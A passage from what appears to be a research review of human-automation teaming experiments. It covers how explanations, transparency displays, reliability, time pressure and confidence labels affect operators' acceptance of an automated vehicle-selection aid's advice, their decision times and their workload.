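The claim that explanations improve accuracy is therefore well supported if accuracy means the share of right choices. In the vehicle task, operators made more right choices because they rejected good advice less often. In the convoy task, they instead accepted bad advice less often, and in Mercado's base-defence task they made both errors less often. The contrast suggests that explanations help operators catch bad advice when the explanations point to something operators can check independently, such as fog or a commander's message. No experiment has tested this idea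 by varying the source of the error within a single task, and the tasks also differ in reliability and in many other ways.

### When accepting bad advice costs more

In the field, rejecting correct advice and accepting incorrect advice seldom have equally serious consequences. An operator who rejects correct advice might send a vehicle that arrives a few minutes later, while one who accepts incorrect advice might lose the vehicle or get someone killed.

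Suppose rejecting a good recommendation costs 1 and accepting a bad one costs k. The average cost per mission is then:

cost = r(1 − H) + k(1 − r)(1 − CR)

The table uses this formula to show how much the fullest display in each experiment would reduce costs, compared with the simplest.

| Experiment | Equal costs (k = 1) | Bad acceptance 10 times as costly | Bad acceptance 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
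| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 23% | 8% | 4% |

In the base-defence experiment, the explanation is about equally valuable however serious each type of mistake is. In the vehicle task, it loses most of its value as accepting incorrect advice becomes more serious, because it mainly prevents the less serious mistake of rejecting correct advice. The remaining 4% comes from a difference of one percentage point in how often operators rejected incorrect advice, which could easily be due to chance.

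An explanation can also do net harm. In the first of the 2025 experiments, the Recommender was right on 80% of missions, so raising the hit rate from .88 to .92 meant that operators accepted 3.2 more good recommendations per 100 missions. If the correct rejection rate also fell by five points, they would accept one more bad recommendation per 100 missions. They would still make more right choices overall, but if accepting a bad recommendation did more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, they would be better off without the explanation. The experiment did not establish a fall this large, but it included too few bad recommendations to confidently rule one out.

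Unequal costs also change how ready operators should be to agree. The best threshold becomes:

c = ln[k(1 − r)/r] / d′

With a reliability of .75, leaning towards agreeing makes sense only when k is below 3. At k = 10, the best threshold for participants with high transparency in the 2024 experiment would be about +0.62, but their actual threshold was −0.36. Adopting the best threshold would reduce the harm from their mistakes by about 45%, far more than the 8% reduction from the explanation. However, they would have to reject over a third of the good advice, which might defeat the purpose of having an aid.

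Operators might adjust their threshold if they knew more was at stake. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) studied this with a similar vehicle task in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants lost more of their bonus for choosing the wrong vehicle on high-risk missions, and on those missions they checked the advice more and rejected more bad recommendations.

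Tatasciore and colleagues tried the same kind of incentive in the first of their 2025 experiments and found no effect on either kind of decision. In both experiments, the larger penalty applied to any wrong choice on a high-risk mission, whether the participant had accepted bad advice or rejected good advice. This gave participants a reason to be more careful, but not to be more suspicious of Plan A. An experiment that penalised only accepting bad advice would be closer to the situation of a supervisor who can tolerate delays but not the loss of a vehicle.

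## Effects on decision time and workload

An explanation takes time to read, but it can save the operator a calculation. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that on-screen information can also reduce how much the operator must keep in working memory.

The work a display saves in the vehicle task depends on whether operators check it. With the medium display, operators who trust the bars can just compare them, but those who check them have to do the whole calculation and then compare their answers with the graph. With the high display, operators can check the hazard symbols and numbers against the map without redoing all the arithmetic.

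Operators could take longer to decide with a partial explanation than with a full one or none. Gegoff and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their 2025 experiment.

### No, medium and high information

The experiment had 142 students in three groups. One group (46 students) saw only the ordinary screen, with the map, the weights and the list of hazards. Another (48) also saw the medium display, and the third (48) saw the high display. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, in an order that varied between participants. The recommendations were correct on 82.5% of missions. In the block without recommendations, the medium and high groups had to choose a vehicle themselves but still had their graphs, which still contained errors.

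The table shows the averages over both blocks, with times for correct decisions only.

| Information | Decision time | Workload (NASA scale, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| Medium | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| High | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

Participants with high information decided significantly faster than those with medium information, by 4.2 seconds, and rated their workload significantly lower, by 6.4 points. Gegoff and colleagues compared the no-information group with the medium and high groups combined, not with the high group alone. The combined groups averaged 17.8 seconds, significantly slower than the no-information group's 14.2 seconds. Their average workload rating was also higher, at 56.1 compared with 51.3, but this difference was not quite significant.

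Combining the groups hides how different they were. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that medium information delayed decisions by 5.7 seconds (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 7.6) and high information by 1.5 seconds (−0.8 to 3.8). The second interval includes zero, so the experiment cannot show whether decisions took longer with the high display than with no display. It also cannot show whether workload differed between these two conditions, because the difference of 1.6 points has an interval from about −4 to 7.

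Gegoff and colleagues think the high display was quick to use because it relied on simple graphical symbols, whereas some other experiments used text or complicated graphics. That may explain why their results differ from those experiments, but it does not fully explain why high information was faster than medium, because the medium display was also a simple bar graph. The high display added the calculation behind each bar, which probably saved time.

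The high group apparently checked the display as well as the medium group did, in less time. When asked whether the information on the display was accurate, both groups answered about equally well. The high group did not choose the right vehicle significantly more often, so the clearest benefits of showing the calculation were in speed and effort.

### Taking the recommendation away

The experiment also tested whether operators did better with the supporting information alone. Gegoff and colleagues predicted that the information would improve accuracy more when operators received no recommendation.

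Participants chose the right vehicle more often with recommendations (.89) than without them (.85). They also decided faster, in an average of 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4, but did not rate their workload lower. The time saving seems to have come from the two groups with extra information. Judging from the published averages, the group without it took about 14 seconds whether or not it received a recommendation. This difference between groups was not statistically significant (p = .09), but it is a reason to doubt that a recommendation alone saves much time when operators still intend to check it.

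The predicted interaction between information and recommendations was not significant either (p = .28). Gegoff and colleagues had also planned to compare the groups within each block, so that they could relate the results to their earlier experiments. With recommendations, participants who had medium or high information were right on 91% of missions, significantly more often than participants with no information. Without recommendations, they were right on 86% of missions, which did not differ significantly from the group with no information.

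The interaction test did not show that the effect of information differed between the blocks with and without recommendations. An effect can be significant in one block and not in the other even when the two effects hardly differ. The planned comparisons support the earlier finding that explanations improve the use of advice, but they are weak evidence that the same information is useless without advice.

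Recommendations may have slightly reduced how carefully participants checked the information. Participants judged its accuracy correctly on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them, a small but statistically significant difference. They still chose the wrong vehicle more often without a recommendation, so the recommendations were worth providing in this task.

### An extra question for two of the groups

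The comparison with the no-information group has a serious weakness, because that group had one less task. After choosing a vehicle, participants in the medium and high groups had three seconds to say whether the information on the display was accurate. The no-information group looked at a blank screen for three seconds instead.

The question came after the choice, so answering it presumably did not count towards decision time. But three seconds is too short to check a graph properly, and participants knew the question was coming. Gegoff and colleagues think participants probably checked the information while they were choosing. The medium and high groups therefore had two tasks to do before choosing a vehicle, compared with one for the no-information group.

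The practice missions suggest that this mattered. All three groups practised without the extra displays or the question and took 17.5 seconds on average, with no significant differences between them. One would expect participants to get faster with practice. The no-information and high groups were faster in the main experiment, but the medium group averaged 19.9 seconds, which was longer than the practice average. Having to check the graph could explain this, although reading it would have taken some time even without the question about its accuracy.

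The question may also have affected the workload ratings, because participants gave them after a block in which they had answered it 60 times.

The medium and high information groups both had to answer the question, so they can still be compared, but the question may have widened the gap between them. The calculation details make errors in the graph easier to find, so operators who only had to choose a vehicle might gain less from them. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with high transparency decided faster and reported lower workload than those with medium transparency, but everyone also had to judge the information, so the same limitation applies.

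A future experiment could give everyone in the medium and high groups the same displays but ask only half of them about accuracy. If the other half were as fast as participants with no information, the question, not the explanation, would have caused the delay in the 2025 experiment.

### Faster than what?

Researchers often report that explanations improve decisions without taking extra time. Whether this is true depends on what the operator would otherwise have seen.

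In a 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues compared high and low transparency without asking participants to judge the information. Correct decisions took 10.68 seconds with high transparency and 11.67 seconds with low transparency. Workload on the ATWIT scale was 4.24 with high transparency and 4.52 with low transparency. Both differences were statistically significant, but the reduction in workload was very small.

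In 2024, participants were one second faster with high information than with low transparency, but in 2025, those with high information were 1.5 seconds slower than those with no information. The two comparisons might be expected to give similar results, because the low display adds so little to the recommendation. The accuracy question is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but the 2024 experiment also allowed 25 seconds for each decision instead of 60, and its participants used both displays. The 2025 delay could also be due to chance.

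| High display compared with | Experiment | Decision time | Perceived workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium display | Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | Faster | Lower |
| Medium display | Gegoff and colleagues, 2025 | 4.2 s faster | 6.4 points lower out of 100 |
| Low display | Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 1.0 s faster | 0.28 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Low display | Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025 (combined analysis) | Faster | Lower |
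| No extra information | Gegoff and colleagues, 2025 | 1.5 s slower, but uncertain | 1.6 points higher out of 100, but uncertain |

The combined analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues found faster decisions and lower workload in comparison with a low display. It used five of the group's six experiments for each measure. For decision time, the researchers left out an experiment that varied how much time participants had. For workload, they left out the first of their 2025 experiments, which mixed the two displays in one block.

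This is good evidence that replacing a minimal display with a full one did not slow students down in the vehicle task, but it does not show whether a partial display would. Adding a graph of final scores without the calculations behind them might well make operators slower. The medium group in the 2025 experiment was the slowest of the three, though the accuracy question makes it hard to know how much a partial explanation alone would slow people down.

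Practice may also affect decision time. In the second of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants were faster overall with high transparency than with low. Times did not differ in the first block of 50 missions, but by the third and last block participants were clearly faster with high transparency. New operators may spend as much time reading the graph as it saves them, and only later learn which parts to look at. If so, a short trial of a new display would underestimate its benefit.

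*Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another experiment with the vehicle task, also found faster decisions and lower workload with high transparency than with low transparency. It comes from the same university, so it adds little evidence about other tasks and displays.

Results from those other tasks are less consistent. Of the experiments on proposals that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, two found faster responses with greater transparency, one found slower responses and one found no difference. None found a change in workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Although that result concerns performance rather than workload, it is a reason not to assume that benefits found repeatedly in one laboratory will appear elsewhere.

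A study of ship navigation suggests that whether explanations save time may depend on how complicated the situation is. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants supervised a system that proposed ways to avoid collisions and explained each proposal by comparing it with alternatives. They reported more workload with the explanations, probably because they had more information to process. One participant thought the comparisons could reduce reaction times when several ships were involved. This was an opinion, not a measurement, but it is plausible. An explanation saves little thinking when there is only one other ship, because the supervisor can easily see why the system proposes a turn, but working out the alternatives for five ships could take much longer than reading about them.

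### Time, effort and attention

Perceived workload and decision time often rise and fall together, but measuring one does not replace measuring the other. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, recommendations made decisions faster without reducing workload. Adding information to the recommendations made decisions slower but did not significantly increase reported workload. An operator may find 17 seconds of matching symbols no more tiring than 14 seconds of mental arithmetic.

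Workload ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of a decision. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants supervised a robot in a maze and gave higher ratings on the NASA scale when it explained more. The increase came mainly from the physical demand item. The researchers attributed it to the extra text, which participants may have experienced as physical effort. Choosing a display may also add to workload. In the first of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants rated their workload higher when they could choose between low and high transparency for each mission, although that block was only half as long. In the second experiment, there was no reliable difference.

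A fuller display can lower workload ratings without making the job easier than it is without the aid. In the 2024 experiment, participants practiced without the Recommender, taking about 14 seconds per mission and rating their workload at about 4.2 on average. With the Recommender and the high display, they were over three seconds faster, but their workload rating was almost the same. The comparison is rough because participants were still learning during practice but were also less tired, though it agrees with the 2025 finding that recommendations did not reduce workload. The high display may mostly have removed effort that the Recommender had added.

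Decision times and workload ratings do not measure what the operator fails to notice elsewhere. Loft and colleagues point out that operators may deliberately check advice less to manage their workload. This could produce both short decision times and low workload ratings. An operator who reads an explanation carefully but neglects another vehicle might get the same scores.

In an experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, Skraaning and Jamieson gave licensed nuclear operators separate displays that showed what a plant-wide automated system was doing. The operators did not report more workload, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. Workload ratings alone would not have revealed these effects. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the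 separate displays drew their attention.

The usual vehicle task cannot show how time spent on decisions affects other work, because participants handle one mission at a time and have nothing else to watch. If a supervisor of several vehicles had to respond to a recommendation every 30 seconds, at the average speeds in the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, decisions would take up 47% of the supervisor's time with no extra information, 66% with medium information and 52% with high information. That would leave about 16, 10 and 14 seconds between recommendations for everything else. The difference between medium and high could matter a great deal to such a supervisor, even though both groups in the experiment had far more time than they needed.

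These figures also assume that the supervisor can switch between tasks instantly and that other work does not interfere with the decision. In earlier experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, time pressure or concurrent tasks made decisions less accurate even when participants received fuller explanations. To measure how much explanations hinder someone supervising several vehicles, researchers would also need to record how quickly that person notices a problem with one vehicle while reading an explanation about another. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has studied how transparent displays affect military pilots' workload.

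## When operators check the explanation and when they do not

Whether operators compare an explanation with the map seems to depend on what they expect to gain. In theories of supervisory monitoring, expected value affects what people look at and, as Tatasciore and colleagues note, how carefully they think about it.

### When a check is worth the effort

A simple formula captures this expected-value account:

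value of checking = (1 − r) × q × L − C

Here r is the aid's reliability, q is the chance that a check reveals an error when there is one, L is the loss from accepting bad advice, and C is the time and effort the check takes. The formula is simplified and ignores, for instance, the chance that a careless check leads the operator to reject good advice.

Suppose a check takes 1 point of effort and reveals 80% of errors, and an operator loses 20 points by accepting bad advice. If the aid is right 65% of the time, a check produces an average net gain of 4.6 points. At 90%, the gain falls to 0.6 points. At 95%, a check produces an average net loss of 0.2 points, so a sensible operator would stop checking even though one recommendation in twenty is wrong.

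Operators should therefore check less when the aid is more reliable and more when mistakes are more serious. They should also check less when they are short of time or have a second task, because checking takes time they need for other work. A good explanation can raise q by making errors easier to see and lower C by saving arithmetic, so operators should be more willing to check it than a poor one. But once they have compared the explanation with the map, they gain less from checking further, and it may be reasonable to stop.

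These predictions depend on how valuable operators expect checking to be, which may differ from its real value. An operator who has never found an error with the bar graph cannot know how many it would reveal. Relying on expected value also makes the account hard to refute, because a researcher can explain almost any behaviour by supposing that operators misjudged the value of checking or found it tiresome. The most useful tests change one term, such as the aid's reliability, and measure whether operators check more or less as predicted.

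### How advice affects a decision

The expected-value account does not explain how people combine advice with what they see for themselves. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this process. In the study, 24 participants watched two aircraft fly towards the same point and had eight seconds to decide whether the aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each participant made 2,400 decisions, half of them with advice that was right 90% of the time. The advice was a short label beside each aircraft, with no explanation.

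The model treats a decision as a race between two counters, one for evidence that the aircraft are in conflict and one for evidence that they are not. Each counter starts at a random level and rises at a steady rate, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. The rates vary from one decision to the next, so the wrong counter sometimes reaches its threshold first.

Advice can speed up the counter for the recommended answer, which the researchers call excitation. It can also slow down the counter for the opposite answer, which they call inhibition:

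rate for the recommended answer = rate without advice + excitation

rate for the opposite answer = rate without advice − inhibition

In the invented example below, the aircraft are in conflict. Each counter has to rise by 3 units. Without advice, the "conflict" counter rises by 2 units per second and the "no conflict" counter by 1. The advice changes one of these rates by 0.6.

| Advice | Effect of the advice | Time for "conflict" to reach its threshold | Time for "no conflict" to reach its threshold |
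|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Correct | Inhibition | 1.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Correct | Excitation | 1.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Wrong | Inhibition | 2.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Wrong | Excitation | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |

With inhibition, correct advice slows the wrong answer, so people choose the right answer more often but no faster. Wrong advice slows the right answer, so people take longer to decide and make more mistakes. With excitation, wrong advice speeds up the wrong answer, so people also make more mistakes, but their correct decisions take no longer.

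The difference matters most when an operator does not look at the aircraft, so that neither counter receives evidence from the screen. Excitation alone would still bring the recommended answer to its threshold after five seconds. Inhibition can only hold an answer back, so an operator who uses advice this way has to look at the aircraft before deciding.

The results fitted inhibition much better than excitation. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94% and hardly changed the time for correct answers (2.08 seconds compared with 2.03). Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 89% to 73%, and participants who still answered correctly took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02. Strickland and colleagues fitted the model and found strong inhibition and only a little excitation. The thresholds barely changed, so participants seemed to require about as much evidence with an aid as without one.

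The aid was still harmful despite inhibition. Participants who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (r = .79). The bonus scheme gave one point for a correct decision and deducted one for most mistakes, but nine for accepting wrong advice. A rough calculation from the average accuracies suggests that participants earned about 62 points per 100 decisions with the aid and would have earned about 69 by ignoring it. They knew that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was substantially larger, but not how much larger.

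A later experiment in *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. Participants mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but the more reliable one also added evidence directly to the recommended answer (excitation). This direct influence was stronger in participants who trusted the aid more. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable. This fits the expected-value account, because people have less to gain from their own evidence when the aid is better at the task.

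The process may also apply to advice from people. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, a similar model gave the same accumulation rates for human and AI advice.

An explanation might affect the race in more than one way. The hazard symbols and adjustments could give operators better evidence about the vehicles, which would help them with both good and bad advice. The "better" labels and green borders might instead act as more advice and push operators towards Plan A whether or not it is right. A mixture of the two could be why operators in the vehicle task usually accept more good advice but do not reliably reject more bad advice.

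This is speculative, because vehicle decisions take ten seconds or more and probably involve several steps that a single race cannot describe. But researchers could test it by comparing response times. If inhibition plays a large part in the vehicle task, participants should take longer to reject a bad Plan A than to choose the same vehicle without advice. The published averages for correct decisions would hide this delay because they combine acceptances and rejections.

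### Reliable and unreliable aids

In 2023 Gegoff and colleagues divided 193 participants into four groups. Each group used an aid with medium or high transparency and a reliability of 65% or 90%. The researchers did not tell participants these percentages, but described the aid as either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable".

The researchers knew of only two earlier experiments that had varied both transparency and reliability. One used a simulated swarm of vehicles. When the aid was more reliable, participants accepted more of its advice without checking and misused the aid more. Transparency improved their accuracy by a similar amount at both levels of reliability. In the other experiment, participants monitored a robot accompanying a team of soldiers, and greater reliability increased their trust but had no other effect.

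Gegoff and colleagues found that the effect of transparency depended on the aid's reliability. Hit rates were much lower for the unreliable aid than for the reliable one with the medium-transparency display, but did not differ significantly with the high-transparency display. The researchers conclude that the calculation details let participants judge each recommendation partly on its merits, not only on the aid's record, and so prevented the disuse that an unreliable aid usually causes.

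That conclusion may be too strong, because hits in this experiment also depended on judging the information correctly. Harmless errors are hard to find with the medium display, and an unreliable aid probably makes more of them. Participants could have scored fewer hits with the unreliable aid even if they accepted as much of its good advice. Scoring the choice of vehicle and the judgement of the information separately would settle the question.

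The fuller explanation, shown in the high display, did not help participants catch a reliable aid's mistakes. They rejected 65% of its bad recommendations with the high display and 67% with the medium display. With the high display, they rejected more of the unreliable aid's bad recommendations (76%), but with the medium display, reliability made no significant difference.

The drop from 76% to 65% is what the expected-value account predicts. The unreliable aid displayed inaccurate information 3.5 times as often, so participants had much more to gain from checking it. They also made correct decisions faster with the reliable aid (14.3 seconds compared with 17.2). The researchers found the same effects, or stronger ones, on the 90 missions that were identical in both conditions, so the difference in speed was not simply due to the reliable aid giving bad advice less often, which may take longer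 to reject.

However, the evidence for the drop is fairly weak. For correct rejections, neither the overall effect of reliability nor its interaction with transparency was significant. The planned comparison within the high-transparency groups was significant (reported p = .02), but this seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .04. Participants with the reliable aid saw at most 12 bad recommendations each, so one decision changed an individual's rate by at least eight percentage points.

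An operator who only has to choose a vehicle, without also judging the information, might check a reliable aid even less. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants judged the information slightly better without a recommendation, so receiving one may also discourage checking slightly. An aid that marks some recommendations as less certain gives operators a reason to check those.

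### When mistakes cost more

Most experiments with the vehicle task do not measure checking directly. Loft and colleagues measured it by giving participants a calculator that they could use, for a fee, to verify the advice. One group had more transparency than the other.

Participants checked more and rejected more bad advice on high-risk missions, where a wrong choice had worse consequences. This fits the expected-value account. They also reported a higher workload on those missions. Loft and colleagues do not think the extra work was necessarily a problem, since it came with better decisions.

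Participants with more transparency used the calculator less. They were no more accurate and did not report lower workload, but unlike those with less transparency, they did not take longer over high-risk missions than low-risk ones. Loft and colleagues count the reductions in checking and decision time as benefits.

Reading the explanation may have served the same purpose as using the calculator, since an operator who can see the aid's arithmetic has less reason to pay to redo it. If so, participants with the fuller display were sensible to use the calculator less, because they saved time and money without losing accuracy.

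But reading the aid's own calculation is a less independent check than making a new one. Participants may have used the calculator less often because the display reassured them, not because they had compared it with the map. Similar overall accuracy does not rule this out, because they could have accepted both more good advice and more bad advice.

A study could separate efficiency from complacency by including some errors that only the calculator could reveal. For example, the aid could calculate all three scores correctly but combine them wrongly, so that the bar graph still matched the map. Participants would probably miss the first few of these errors whatever their reasons for neglecting the calculator. After feedback, those who had neglected it because they thought the display was enough should start using it again, while those who had simply stopped checking might not.

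The financial penalty in the experiment also makes it hard to know how operators would behave in the field. A supervisor who can check independently with one free click might keep checking even when given a good explanation, while one who has to radio another team for the information might stop much sooner.

### Time pressure and a second task

When time is short, a fuller explanation could save operators work or give them more to read than they can manage. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) compared limits of 25 and 12 seconds per mission, the shorter of which was demanding but not impossible. In the other 2024 vehicle experiment, participants who had up to 25 seconds took about 11 on average to make correct decisions, so a 12-second limit would have interrupted many of the slower ones.

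Participants used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had only 12 seconds. Greater transparency increased accuracy, trust and perceived usability, but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

An explanation can help operators under time pressure without reducing the effect of that pressure. Suppose that d′ with a minimal display falls from 2.0 to 1.5 when time is short. If a fuller display raised d′ by 0.3 in both cases, d′ would fall from 2.3 to 1.8, and the loss from time pressure would still be 0.5. If the fuller display also offset some of the pressure, d′ might fall only from 2.3 to 2.1. Tatasciore and Loft's results are closer to the first pattern, although their failure to detect an offset does not prove that the explanation helped equally at both time limits. Even in the first pattern, the explanation would be worth having, because hurried operators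 with it would do almost as well as unhurried operators without it.

In 2023, Tatasciore and colleagues studied a second task that participants had to perform without automated help. They later wrote that transparency did not appear to make up for the accuracy lost to the extra task. In both experiments, greater transparency improved sensitivity, mainly by raising hit rates, and made participants more inclined to agree with the aid.

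According to the expected-value account, operators skip more checks when they have less time and more work because each check takes more away from their other tasks. A fuller display can make checking easier, but operators still have to compare several symbols and numbers with the map. If they skip that comparison and use only the labels and borders, they can accept good advice quickly but have little chance of noticing bad advice.

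Operators may also start checking the explanation but not finish. Strickland and colleagues warned in 2021 that imperfect advice could be poorly suited to urgent decisions, because people who rely on inhibition take longer to reach the right answer when the advice is wrong. Operators would then need the most time on missions where they should reject the advice.

A second task can also change the quality of the evidence people gather. In the prospective memory experiments that Strickland and colleagues discuss, people have to remember to respond differently to certain items while they do another task. When the main task is demanding, as in air traffic control, having to remember this can slow the rate at which people gather evidence for their main decision. If the same happens to someone supervising vehicles, the advice would influence their decision more, even if they trusted it no more than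 before.

### Letting operators choose

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether operators check an explanation more carefully when they have asked for it. In their two 2025 experiments, they included a block in which participants could choose low or high transparency for each mission. They reasoned that someone who chooses high transparency must expect the extra information to be useful, and should therefore read it properly.

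In the first experiment, participants rated each mission's difficulty after a short preview and then chose a display. In the second, they began each mission with the low display and could switch to the fuller, high display at any time with one click and no delay. The researchers had considered making the high display slow or cluttered, as it might be in the field, but did not because participants in a pilot study were already reluctant to use it.

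Participants remained reluctant to choose high transparency, doing so on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Individual participants varied widely around these averages, as the table shows.

| Use of the high display | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 21 |
| On some missions | 57 | 55 |
| On every mission | 4 | 12 |

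Participants were more likely to choose the high display when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated mission difficulty at an average of 5.5 out of 10 before choosing the high display and 3.9 before choosing the low one. Because the ratings came first, the display could not have affected them. The second experiment did not collect difficulty ratings, but 63% of those who used the high display at least once said that difficulty had guided their choice, mentioning missions with several relevant hazards or awkward weights.

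Higher stakes had little effect. In the first experiment, participants chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the true increase is unlikely to be more than about seven percentage points. This fits poorly with the expected-value account, because a larger penalty should make any useful check more valuable.

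The researchers doubt that participants failed to take the risk seriously, because the same kind of penalty had increased checking in the earlier experiment by Loft and colleagues. In that experiment, participants could verify the advice with a calculator, whereas the fuller display mainly showed them the aid's own calculation. Participants may have thought the display would save them effort on a hard mission but not make them more likely to be right. If so, they had little reason to choose it just because a mission was risky.

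Letting participants choose the display did not improve accuracy. In the first experiment, the hit rate was .91 when they could choose, compared with .92 when they always had the high display and .88 when they always had the low one. If they had chosen the high display on a random 39% of missions, the expected hit rate would be about .90. The extra .01 might mean that they chose it where it helped most, but it could easily be chance. Neither experiment found a reliable difference in correct rejections or sensitivity between choice and either assigned display.

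The first experiment was a poor test of letting participants choose their display, because sensitivity was no better with an assigned high display than with a low one, so participants had little to gain by choosing. The second experiment was a fairer test, because results with its assigned displays were closer to those of the group's earlier work. Choice still did not improve accuracy over either display. Participants trusted the aid more when they had a choice than when they were assigned the low display, but this does not show that they used it better.

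It is also unclear whether participants chose the fuller display too rarely. Comparing accuracy between the two displays would not settle this, because participants chose the fuller one for missions they found harder. It could therefore appear to go with more mistakes even if the explanation helped a great deal. Researchers could address this by occasionally, at random, showing participants the display they had not chosen. They could then compare similar missions on which participants had asked for the explanation but only some had received it.

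People may need practice to learn how useful an explanation is. In the second experiment, participants assigned the high display did no better than those with the low display in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, they had higher hit rates and sensitivity than the low-display group. Participants who could choose therefore had little experience to guide them in the first block, and may have rejected a display that would have become useful later.

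Tatasciore and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that let participants choose whether to see information. In that study, which used another vehicle task, one group could request information as needed, while the other stepped through all of it in a fixed order. The first group requested information on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the aid more than the second group, with similar accuracy.

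People were probably faster in this comparison because they could skip some items instead of stepping through all of them. The result does not show that choosing is better than seeing everything at once. The 2025 experiments compared choice with displays that appeared immediately and found no significant difference in decision times. Information on request may therefore be useful when operators would otherwise have to go through a series of screens, but it is less useful when a compact graph can show everything together.

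### Unwilling or unable to check

According to the expected-value account, operators miss errors mainly because they decide not to look. If so, reminding them to look should help. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested such a reminder in the vehicle task. When participants' trust seemed inappropriate, feedback told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not improve how accurately they used the aid or make the fuller explanation more beneficial.

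Participants may have ignored the reminder, which did not make checking easier or increase the consequences of mistakes. But some may have checked carefully and still missed the error. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* provides some support for the second possibility. Attention control is the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore distractions. In that study, participants with better attention control used the aid more accurately when it was more transparent, while those with worse attention control did not benefit.

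That result does not prove that participants with lower attention control tried to check, because they may have found checking more tiring and chosen to skip it more often. A payment for accuracy might persuade participants who find checking tiring to do it more often, but it would do little for those who cannot keep track of all the symbols and numbers. The second group would probably need a display with fewer things to compare.

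Decision times and errors cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Gegoff and colleagues suggested tracking participants' eye movements or hiding parts of the display until participants uncover them. Either method could show whether someone who accepted bad advice had looked at both the hazard on the map and the space on the graph where its symbol should have been.

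## Telling operators how certain the system is

Operators who cannot check every recommendation might do better if they knew which ones to doubt. A system can help by stating either what is uncertain about the environment, such as the effect of fog, or its overall confidence in the recommendation.

A recommendation can be certain even when the environment is not. Suppose arrival time carries 80% of the weight in the recommendation and Vehicle 1 will arrive 20 minutes before Vehicle 2. Vehicle 1 is the right choice even if nobody knows how fog will affect its fuel consumption. But if the vehicles would arrive only a minute apart, slight doubt about how fog affects speed could make the recommendation little better than a guess.

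An operator who reads that the effect of fog is uncertain may have a newer weather report than the system, but still has to work out whether the fog could change the ranking. A confidence statement spares the operator that work but doesn't identify which factors are uncertain.

Confidence statements also change fewer decisions than one might expect. When an operator is choosing between two plans and has no other evidence, it makes sense to accept the advice whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be right. Those probabilities correspond to odds of 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the difference changes the decision only if the operator's own evidence against the advice is stronger than 1.5 to 1 but weaker than 9 to 1.

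### Confidence labels in the vehicle task

In a 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether confidence labels helped 131 students use the Recommender. Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. Sixty-seven students saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", and the other 64 saw no labels. The researchers explained in training that "somewhat" meant 60% and "highly" meant 90%.

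These figures were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the advice was right on 30 of the 50 missions labeled "somewhat confident" and 45 of the 50 labeled "highly confident".

Besides affecting accuracy, decision time and workload, high transparency raised trust from 2.41 to 2.60 on a 1-to-5 scale and perceived usability from 57.6 to 61.1 out of 100. The confidence labels had no significant overall effect on any of these measures.

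The table shows averages over both levels of transparency. For the group with labels, the last two rows separate missions by which label appeared.

| Missions | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Decision time | Workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without labels | .88 | .73 | 1.99 | −0.31 | 11.3 s | 4.44 |
| Group with labels | .89 | .72 | 1.98 | −0.33 | 11.1 s | 4.32 |
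| "Somewhat confident" only | .87 | .74 | 1.87 | −0.23 | 12.0 s | 4.47 |
| "Highly confident" only | .91 | .64 | 1.80 | −0.53 | 10.3 s | 4.18 |

Participants did pay attention to the labels. When the label showed only moderate confidence in the Recommender's advice, they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good, took longer to make correct decisions and reported more workload. Their bias changed, but their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two labels. Tatasciore and colleagues think the labels had no overall effect because the two appeared equally often and their effects roughly cancelled out.

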